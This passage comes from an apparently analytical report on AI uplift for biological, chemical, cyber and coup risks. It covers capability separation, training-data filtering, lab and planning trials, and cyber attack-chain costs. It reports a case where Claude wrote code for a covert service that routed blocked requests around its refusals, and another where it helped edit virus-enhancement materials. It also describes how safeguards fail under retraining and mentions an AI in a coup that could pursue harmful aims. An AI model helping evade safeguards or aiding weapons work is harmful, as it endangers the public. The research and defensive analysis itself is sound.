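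Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against such misuse, audits for hidden loyalties, and wider access to the most capable systems so that no small group has them alone. Anthropic has adopted a rule of this kind. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train its models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review article, observes that people usually reserve this kind of conscientious objection for those with genuine moral commitments, such as soldiers and doctors. The rule could replace some of the protection that reluctant accomplices provide. But it lasts only as long as the people training the model keep it, and Davidson and colleagues count the leaders of AI projects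 among the possible plotters.

The plotters would also have to trust the AI that replaced soldiers and officials. If it turned out to have harmful aims of its own, they would have given it the power to pursue them, so an attempted coup could lead to loss of control.

### Whether dangerous skill comes with general skill

These worries about accomplices and planning would remain even if a model contained no knowledge of weapons. But for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, it matters a great deal whether developers can build a capable assistant that lacks the dangerous skills.

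Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, studied how closely models' results on safety tests follow their general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general tests of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores, so they used it as a single measure of general capability. They then ranked the models by that measure and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed.

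Models with higher general scores also knew more about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Even a model built for programming may know a good deal of biology. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives its coding model 78.1% on the WMDP biology questions, against 86.4% for the best model in the comparison. Random guessing would score 25%. But O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so part of a high score may reflect how the questions are written.

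The correlation holds for the models that developers have built, but it might not hold for every model they could build. Most language models learn from similar collections of web text, which include virology, and more capable models generally learn more of everything in them. Developers could still leave virology out, just as a school could stop teaching chemistry even though pupils who are good at mathematics tend to be good at chemistry too.

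### Where Mythos Preview's cyber ability came from

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In a test of writing working attacks for already fixed flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working attack by morning.

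Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities. They attribute the abilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. If they are right, a company that is only trying to make a model better at programming may also make it better at carrying out attacks.

*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post written without inside information, suggests that Anthropic trained the model directly on cyber attacks. In reinforcement learning, a model practises a task and is rewarded when it succeeds. Cyber attacks suit this method because a program can check whether an attack worked and there is plenty of free software to practise on. According to the post, the model improved enormously at cyber tasks, substantially at programming and less at most other things, whereas making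 a model larger usually brings modest gains in all areas.

On this account, developers could leave the ability out by not training for it. But others could add it to models they already have, and the post predicts that existing open-weight models could reach a similar level within a year.

Anthropic knows what it trained the model to do, so its statement deserves more weight than an outsider's guess, although outsiders can't check it. The two accounts are also closer than they seem. Attacking software is similar to writing and debugging it, so the ability could have come largely from intensive training in programming. The ability would still be hard to separate from a useful skill, but that wouldn't mean that progress in every field produces better hackers. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is on par with Mythos Preview on a range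 of cyber tests. Either general improvement in both companies' models or training for cyber tasks at both companies could explain this.

Two later models provide better evidence, because Anthropic says it intentionally avoided training either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 on cyber tasks. Anthropic compared both with Mythos 5, its strongest model for cyber attacks at the time:

| Result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
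|---|---|---|---|
| Software targets in which the model found a flaw that caused at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Software targets it took over completely | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Working attacks on old Firefox flaws, out of 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |

Opus 5 had no deliberate cyber training, yet it produced about six times as many working Firefox attacks as Opus 4.8, which is strong evidence that the skill grows with general ability. But while Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on many general tests and at finding flaws, it was much worse at exploiting them. Leaving cyber tasks out of its training may explain part of that gap, but the comparison can't show how much because the models may differ in other ways.

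The difference was smaller when the UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on whole attacks against simulated networks. The institute judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview at attacking small company networks with weak security, once it had access to them. These networks had outdated software and reused passwords, so an attacker may have needed planning more than skill at exploiting new flaws. However, on the security company Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks, Opus 5 completed only 33.7% of the challenges, compared with 47.0% for Mythos 5.

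When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had also experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. Opus 4.7 was less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, but it was also less capable overall, so the difference doesn't show whether the experiment worked.

### Removing a subject from the training data

Separation may be easier in biology if a dangerous ability depends on specialised facts that a model has to get from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

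A program first searched every document for terms associated with biological threats. About 92% of the documents for the main stage of training contained too few of these terms to be flagged. The strictest filter discarded the rest. A milder version used a small language model to review the flagged documents for the final stage of training and keep those that seemed harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

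The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, including common-sense reasoning and 53 subjects outside biology. On a version of the WMDP biology test that didn't show the possible answers together, the filtered models did no better than chance.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing subject, as someone who had downloaded them might. The filtered models substantially resisted learning it through 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Protections added after training had withstood less than a tenth as much retraining. One of those protections, circuit breaking, soon failed even when models were retrained on harmless encyclopaedia articles.

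Filtering worked much less well when O'Brien and colleagues gave the models the missing information. They had Claude write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, each meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when they could see the abstract, because they had kept the general ability to read a passage and use it. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, kept models from doing well even with the abstract. But none of the protections, alone or combined, still worked when the models were retrained and then given the abstracts.

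This result supports the case for general capability, but the test mostly measured reading comprehension. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can search for dangerous information, a person could use the same search tool without the model. A harder test would measure whether a filtered model can turn a technical paper into help that its reader couldn't work out alone. The models were also much smaller than today's leading ones, and a stronger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the ordinary biology in its training data.

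Other experiments suggest that filtering may be easier to undo. *DETER* (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, in models of up to about one billion parameters. Training on only 100,000 tokens of medical text, about 3,000 times less than O'Brien and colleagues used, made the largest filtered model as good at predicting such text as an unfiltered one. Training the model to suppress the subject raised the amount needed to 2.09 million tokens, still only 0.01% of its original training text.

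The two results may be compatible. A model can get better at predicting medical text by learning its vocabulary and style, but it needs particular facts to answer questions. The results also came from models of different sizes and covered different subjects. Together, the results show that a filter can look strong or weak depending on what researchers count as recovery.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that a developer could restore filtered dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful applications, fairly efficiently, though doing so would still be quite expensive for an adversary. This would suit a company that wanted to offer trusted biologists a fuller version of its model. But the paper also warns that filtering changes a model's underlying abilities, when developers mainly want to control which of those abilities users can reach.

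Specialised biological models provide clearer examples of dangerous abilities being separated from general ones. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes ESM3-open, a protein model with filtered training data. Filtering made it much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but barely affected its predictions for other proteins. Retraining Evo 2 on viral genomes that its developers had excluded improved some dual-use abilities, but nobody knows how well the model would have performed without the filter.

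A specialised model has few ways to compensate for missing training data. It can't search for a paper or use another program, but a general-purpose assistant may be able to do both. Success in filtering the training data of protein models is therefore weak evidence that filtering would make an assistant safe.

### The reply in favour of specific thresholds

People who favour domain-specific thresholds can accept much of this argument, because a threshold is useful if it tells a company when to act. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with existing chemical and biological weapons, so it applies automated filters, access controls and protections against theft of the model. It found that Opus 5 had not crossed its higher threshold, which concerns the ability to replace rare specialists. In cybersecurity, Anthropic lets Opus 5 search source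 code for flaws but blocks requests to write attacks. Separate tests for finding and exploiting flaws helped it make that distinction, which a single score for general capability would not have supported.

General capability also has no obvious stopping point. Each new model may be better at planning and troubleshooting, whether it is helping nurses, accountants or attackers, but a rising average score doesn't show when the danger becomes unacceptable. The threshold in President Biden's order was general, but it measured the computing used to train a model rather than any particular harm.

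This is a good reason to keep specific thresholds, but companies still rely on general capability when they apply them. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model has crossed the threshold for existing weapons. It treats Opus 5 as if it had, partly because Opus 5 is broadly more capable than Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic already treated that way. On automated tests related to new weapons, Opus 5 matched or slightly outperformed Mythos 5, but Anthropic judged from other evidence that Mythos 5 was the stronger model in that field.

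Tests of whole attacks can address part of the problem. The UK AI Security Institute's tests on simulated networks measure planning and recovery from mistakes as well as technical knowledge, but they cover only one kind of harm. Researchers can't safely test a whole biological attack this way, so they have to use harmless substitutes for parts of it. A coup would be even harder to test for, because much of the AI system's work would be ordinary administration. A test could show that a model does such work well, but not whether the person giving it orders intends to seize power.

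## What controlled trials in biology and chemistry have found

Since 2024, researchers have run controlled trials on paper, at computers and in laboratories to test whether AI supplies skills that attackers lack. AI has helped most with questions that people answer at a computer. Its benefit for laboratory work has been smaller and much less certain, and few researchers have studied chemistry.

### Planning on paper

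The trials that RAND and OpenAI published in 2024 are now mainly of historical interest, because they tested models from 2023. Neither found a statistically significant uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.64 for the difference in how viable the plans in RAND's exercise were. If the model had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least that large in 64% of such trials.

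In OpenAI's study, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of answers by an average of 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the 50 biologists with doctorates and by 0.25 points for the 50 students. The experts gained more, as people who expect AI to help skilled attackers first would predict, but a difference this small could easily be chance.

In 2025 Anthropic ran a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). One group used basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

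According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Anthropic's trials showed notable uplift and contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. Anthropic calls that decision precautionary. In groups of about ten, one unusually able participant can shift the average considerably, so such a trial can justify little more than a precaution.

### Ten beginners at Los Alamos

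All these exercises ended with a written answer. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, tested whether AI could improve people's hands-on laboratory work. They recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had no experience of laboratory biology. The task took about three days and involved getting bacteria to produce a harmless protein related to insulin.

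Five people had only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Three people with o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one without it. After a second attempt, four with o1 and three without it had finished. If o1 made no difference, the o1 group would still lead by at least as much by chance about a quarter of the time on the first attempt, and half the time after the second.

Specialists also helped anyone who got stuck, so a beginner working alone would probably do worse than either group. The researchers observed that an earlier version of ChatGPT with vision and voice often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model mostly avoided this mistake, but its users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

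Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that laboratory trials will usually be too small for significance tests, and that researchers should instead record in detail how people use the AI system. These records can explain why a model helps or fails. But estimating how many more people could carry out an attack also requires success rates, which take a much larger trial to measure.

### The Active Site trial

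The largest laboratory trial so far ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Active Site, a research non-profit, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' practical experience of the relevant methods. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Righetti, one of the senior authors, also produced the estimates of deaths from AI-assisted bioterrorism.

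Participants worked alone for up to 39 sessions of four hours each, spread over eight weeks. Their five tasks together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that cannot reproduce by itself and is relatively safe to study. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

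An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous biology. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet-only group, including AI-written summaries in search results, so its members had something close to the internet as it was before ChatGPT. Four of them later admitted using AI occasionally to study, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

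The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues had also registered their main measure in advance, which was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, and five of the 76 without it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results for each task:

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
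|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The trial found no significant difference in the main measure, but with only nine successes it could not have ruled out a fairly large one. People with AI succeeded 0.79 times as often as people without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

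Hong and colleagues had expected far more successes when they planned the trial. They assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. Subject specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27% for the two groups. Given the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Given the model's assumptions, there is an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. They did this analysis after the trial and had not registered it in advance, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

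The 1.4-fold gain also applies to one task, and an attack would require several. A gain of that size at each of five independent tasks would multiply the chance of completing them all by more than five. The actual increase would probably be much smaller, because the trial's results suggest that people who succeed at one task are more likely to succeed at others. If success at assembling DNA were unrelated to success at producing the virus, about four of the 153 participants would have managed both, but nine did.

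There were other signs that AI helped. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the final one in assembling DNA. The AI group also grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI grew the cells successfully, compared with 63% of those without it. That difference was statistically significant, but it was one of many comparisons, and some will look significant by chance.

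The cell-growing result is also relevant to the argument that tacit knowledge keeps beginners out. More than half the people without AI managed to grow cells in eight weeks with no teacher, although the task requires clean technique and a trained eye and the researchers had expected it to be difficult. Far fewer could assemble DNA, which involves a lot of planning and analysis.

Participants often found AI disappointing in practice. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. People with AI considered it less useful at the end than in the second week, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Heavier AI users were no more successful at growing cells than lighter users, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine.

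The trial gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and did not require them to obtain materials. They did the tasks separately, and the researchers had simplified some of the tasks. Making a dangerous virus would be much harder, so the success rate of about 6% is not an estimate of how many undergraduates could do it.

### Wrong advice and unskilled hands

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND published a closer look at the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. Their analysis weakens the case for reading the results as confirmation that laboratory skill cannot come from a chatbot, as some people did when the results appeared.

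They focused on assembling DNA. Before starting the laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable method for joining them. A language model ought to be most useful for desk work like this.

In the AI group, 60 people got as far as requesting materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones, but only 12 produced the correct DNA. This made it look as though about four in five people with a sound plan had failed at the practical work, but many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method.

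Only 29 people therefore had a plan that could have worked. Of these, 12 succeeded, so the success rate for the practical work could have been as high as 41%, about twice the rate based on the original count.

As a rough estimate, if all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would have assembled the DNA, compared with 18% in the internet group. The true figure would probably be lower, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory.

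The internet group faced the same choices without AI and requested correct materials at a similar rate, so there is no good evidence that the models made people worse at this task, but they also didn't help where they should have. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and that the 2025 models coped much less well with poorly written questions. Both findings suggest that a repeat of the trial could show more uplift. Even with good advice, though, many people would still fail at the practical work, since 17 of the 29 with a workable plan did not succeed.

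### When the person is the weak link

Models from the same period gave novices much more help in a study that required no laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* covers eight sets of difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten people from fields such as philosophy and English answered written questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience did longer computing tasks, usually one each, with or without AI.

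Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, so people with AI were right about three and a half times as often. They were still wrong more than four times in five. The study's headline result, that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so their ratio is larger than the ratio of the chances themselves.

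Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert results. On a test of practical virology, for example, they scored 28%, compared with 22% for experts and 5% for novices using only the internet. The comparison favors the novices, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

On many of the tests, the models scored higher alone than novices did using them. In molecular biology, the models scored 49% alone, while novices using them scored 25%. Testing only novices with models would have underestimated the models, so Vaccaro and colleagues want the AI system tested by itself as well.

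The novices had difficulty knowing when to trust an answer. Most tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models generally scored higher, but participants with AI who said they were completely certain were right only about 45% of the time.

Deferring to a model is a good strategy only when the model is more likely to be right than the user, and a novice cannot easily tell when that is the case. In the Active Site trial, models often recommended the wrong pieces of DNA, and a participant who always deferred would have wasted weeks on them.

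On some tests, novices with AI did as well as or better than a model working alone. On a test about human pathogens, they scored 41%, the same as the average model alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, they scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%. However, some participants had found questions from that exam online, which may have raised their scores. Comparing novices with the best model also favors AI, since a novice would not know in advance which model was best.

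If users don't get all the help that capable models could give, uplift can grow even when the models stay the same. Users may learn to ask better questions or give the whole task to an AI agent. For computer-based work, how well a model performs alone may therefore be a better guide to future risk than how well today's novices perform with it. In a laboratory, a person still has to do the work unless robots can.

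### Trials with trained biologists

Anthropic has also run trials in which people with doctorates in biology wrote scenarios for a catastrophic biological attack, which specialists then judged for feasibility. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report from April 2026, describes these trials. Anthropic compared the results with what people could have done using the tools of 2023. No participant produced a plan without critical shortcomings, and neither did a model working alone with software tools, but specialists in the field consistently produced scenarios that were largely feasible.

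The difference suggests that the participants lacked judgement more than information. Specialists who tested Mythos Preview said that it was very good at combining published findings, even across several fields, but poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones. It also tended to overcomplicate experiments, though a specialist can correct for both faults.

Another trial tested whether people could work out a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus that scientists had already described in print. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card, lists an average of 4.3 critical failures for participants using Mythos Preview, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Opus 4.6 seems unlikely to be less helpful than its predecessor, so differences between the participants probably explain some of these gaps.

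Even when a single critical failure is enough to ruin the work, a modest drop in the average number of failures can make complete success much more likely. If failures occurred independently and at random, reducing the average from 6.6 to 4.3 would raise the chance of a protocol with none about tenfold, from 0.14% to 1.4%. Complete success would still be too rare to appear in a small trial.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not reach its threshold for novel weapons, but that conclusion depends on how the company interprets the threshold. Its policy refers to models that can "significantly help" attackers, and Anthropic acknowledges that under a very literal reading many models already do so, because they make people more productive. The company therefore asks whether a model is comparable to continuous access to a world-leading expert. By that standard, a model could save a skilled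 team a lot of time and still fall below the threshold.

The evidence also comes from very few people. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably does not cross the threshold for novel weapons. But it notes that the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and objects that Anthropic reported no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk, even though the company had let outsiders examine a version of the model for other dangers. Both criticisms are reasonable, because the conclusion rests largely on expert opinions that nobody outside the company can check.

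The trials with trained biologists also went no further than plans and protocols. No public trial appears to have measured how much AI helps trained biologists in the laboratory, though they are the most likely to turn good advice into results.

### Chemistry

There are very few trials in chemistry. Anthropic relied on the opinions of two experts in defence against chemical weapons for Mythos Preview, and three for Mythos 5.1. Neither group's opinions provide a measured comparison of people with and without AI.

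The main controlled study is by Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN) and had 527 non-expert participants, about 137 of them in chemistry. The chemistry participants had taken at least one college course in the subject but had not finished a degree in it. They planned an attack as an invented lone attacker with $7,500, and nobody carried out any part of a plan.

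Gupta and colleagues divided participants into three groups. One group spent a day planning with a search engine, and another spent a day planning with an AI model that Amazon had not yet released. The third group planned with a search engine on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing who had used AI, giving separate scores for technical quality and for operational matters, such as avoiding the police.

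An improvement counted as "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring range, both for plans that people wrote from scratch with AI and for plans they revised with it. In chemistry, the model did not meet this standard and produced no technical uplift, although specialists rated its instruction as expert-level or better for 69% of the plans made with it. Good instruction is apparently not enough to improve a plan if people can find what they need with a search engine.

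The same method found material uplift in planning for radiological weapons. This shows that it can detect an effect, which makes its null result in chemistry more convincing. But its standard is strict, so a real but smaller improvement could have fallen short of it.

The model appeared to help people revise the operational parts of their chemical plans. But no group worked without AI on both days, with only a search engine for revisions, so some or all of the improvement may have come from the second day's work.

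Chemistry has no equivalent of the Active Site trial, though Active Site mentions chemical synthesis as a subject for future studies. Until someone runs such a trial, the claim that AI makes chemical weapons easier to produce depends on extrapolating from written plans, exam scores and expert opinion.

### Five biology cases from Anthropic

Participants in a trial do what the researchers ask, so a trial cannot show what people choose to do with AI. The biology cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report provide some evidence about that.

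In May 2026 Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed work at a military research institute to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could help it spread and evade immunity. The request came through the covert service that diverted questions Claude would refuse. The service had dozens of users in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. Claude later helped edit the project's research materials. It also wrote much of the code for diverting the questions, after the operator described this as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

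The scientist whom Anthropic's filters limited to its weakest models exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Labels in the data suggested that the research group probably had physical samples of the virus.

The grant application that Opus 5 drafted in about an hour was about the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Its stated aim, weakening a virus by removing a gene, is ordinary medical research, but the same knowledge could help someone keep a virus dangerous. The other two cases involved venoms and toxins. One researcher was looking for new painkillers and antidepressants. The other redesigned several toxins for a national research programme and asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports.

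Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, asked outside experts whether the company had uncovered a weapons programme. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said there was no way to tell. The pathogens already threaten public health, so scientists have good reasons to study them, and armies also fund medical research to protect their troops. Hidden accounts could indicate a secret programme, but Koblentz pointed out that ordinary scientists might also evade restrictions to get the best tools. His objection is strong because scientists in countries that Anthropic excludes have no open way to use Claude.

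The cases are also weak evidence about uplift, because nobody knows what the same scientists would have achieved without Claude. Drafting a grant application quickly saves time, but it does not show that the user could not have written it alone. The cases do establish that trained people with institutional backing, some of whom apparently have laboratories and virus samples, are using AI for work that could be dangerous. The Active Site trial excluded people with that kind of experience.

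### Why the results go out of date

The Active Site trial began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. Developers launched four new frontier models during the trial, according to METR, which evaluates AI models and took part. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, and the analysis of the models' mistakes followed nine months later.

Larger trials would give more precise answers but would not solve the timing problem. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate at the usual 5% significance level. That is more than four times the size of the Active Site groups. The original trial cost $1.9 million and took a four-person team more than a year. METR thinks later trials could be quicker and that finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money.

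Based on lessons from the trial, METR proposes dealing with the delay by running large trials about twice a year, each with several models, and using faster tests to judge individual releases in between. It also recommends that researchers begin pilot studies with experts now, because these are harder to design, and that companies build safeguards before a trial shows they are urgently needed.

METR also warns that a trial may underestimate what a model can do for a determined attacker, who could spend months learning to use it or building extra tools. Even so, METR says the 2025 results led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. This was reasonable at the time, since the forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate and it made no measurable difference. But the results give much less reason to lower estimates of the risk from newer models.

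METR's plan also assumes that a company can correct a mistake. If a trial shows that a model helps novices more than its developer thought, the developer can strengthen the filters on its own service within weeks. It cannot do that for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so the evidence would have to come before release.

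## How uplift is measured in cyber attacks

Researchers can test AI in cyber attacks without most of the delays of a laboratory trial. They can build a simulated network, have an AI agent attack it many times, and use a program to check whether each attack worked. But most of these tests measure what a model can do by itself, whereas measuring uplift requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

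Cyber attacks also happen every day, so an analyst doesn't have to estimate the number of attempts from almost no cases, as Righetti did for bioterrorism. But the records are poor. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) points out that criminals reveal little about their operations, especially the failures, and that victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

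An intruder usually finds out quickly whether an attempt has worked and can easily try again. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success (an invented figure), fifty independent attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and repeated failures may alert the target. Even so, AI can increase the harm by letting attackers try more often, as Brundage and colleagues predicted.

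All the work in a cyber attack is digital, so an AI system can in principle do all of it. Vaccaro and colleagues' third test, in which the AI system works alone, is a useful addition to a human trial in biology but has become the main test in cybersecurity. This test gives a rough idea of what an unskilled user could get from the model, but it doesn't show how much the model adds to the hacking tools that people already have.

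### Costs along the attack chain

Security specialists often describe an intrusion as a chain of seven stages, from researching the target to stealing or destroying its data. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) used this chain in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* to work out where AI would save attackers time and effort. They argue that some stages have been so slow or demanding that only well-resourced groups could attempt complex attacks, and that the main danger is AI making those stages much faster and easier.

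Researchers chose seven common types of cyber attack, such as phishing and malware, based on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in such attacks. For each type, they looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take up a large share of the attacker's resources. They then tested a model on tasks from those stages to estimate how much it could reduce the resources needed for the attack.

To check the bottlenecks, ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated the resources needed to repeat 13 major attacks without AI. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues counted a stage as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the resources.

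| Stage | Attacker's work | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researching the target | 19.2% | 7 |
| Weaponization | Preparing the tools for the attack | 35.9% | 9 |
| Delivery | Getting the tools to the target | 8.3% | 4 |
| Exploitation | Using a flaw to get in | 9.8% | 4 |
| Installation | Securing lasting access | 3.2% | 2 |
| Command and control | Directing the compromised machines | 6.4% | 3 |
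| Actions on objectives | Stealing data or doing damage | 17.6% | 5 |

A single attack can change these averages substantially. Excluding the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign lowers the last stage's share from 17.6% to 11%. The averages also depend on the experts' assumption that a typical Google specialist would do the work. For a beginner who could not prepare the tools at any price, no meaningful cost can be given for that stage.

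An invented example shows why the distribution of costs matters. In each case, AI cuts the cost of one stage by 90%.

| Stage | Without AI | AI automates research | AI automates tool-building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | $5,000 | $500 | $5,000 |
| Building the tools | $70,000 | $70,000 | $7,000 |
| Getting in | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Taking the data | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
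| Total | $100,000 | $95,500 | $37,000 |

A group with $1 million could afford ten attacks without AI. Automating the research would barely change that number, but automating the tool-building would raise it to 27. Breaking into the target would then be the most expensive stage, at about 40% of the cost of an attack, so an evaluator would have to look for bottlenecks again after each large advance.

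The costs of each stage of an attack add up, whereas the chances of success in Sandberg and Nelson's model multiply. Even if building the tools became free, the attack in the example would still cost $30,000. An AI system that makes one stage trivial can therefore have a limited effect on an attacker who could already complete every stage, and a huge effect on one who was stuck at that stage.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 challenges. It succeeded in 40% of the tasks on avoiding detection but only about 6% of those on exploiting flaws. They concluded that AI in early 2025 mostly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale. Models have since become far better at exploiting flaws, so the results are now more outdated than the method.

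### Trials with people and tests of models alone

No recent trial comparing attackers with and without AI appears to match the Active Site trial in size and design. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed 41 people who used AI during a live 24-hour hacking contest, while autonomous agents attempted the same challenges. This design can show whether a person adds anything to the AI system. The researchers did not randomly assign anyone to work without AI, so the study can't show how much AI helped the participants.

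*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compared one novice using an AI agent with 29 people who had entered a contest the year before. The novice took part for almost a year, so the comparison can't separate the agent's help from what the novice learned. One person's results are also weak evidence about novices in general.

This gap has practical causes. Murray and colleagues would like to see controlled trials but describe them as costly and sometimes infeasible. For example, nobody could run a realistic trial in which a state's best hackers attack real espionage targets.

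Evidence about models working alone is much better. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures "time horizons", the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, based on how long they take human experts. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then significantly exceeded that trend.

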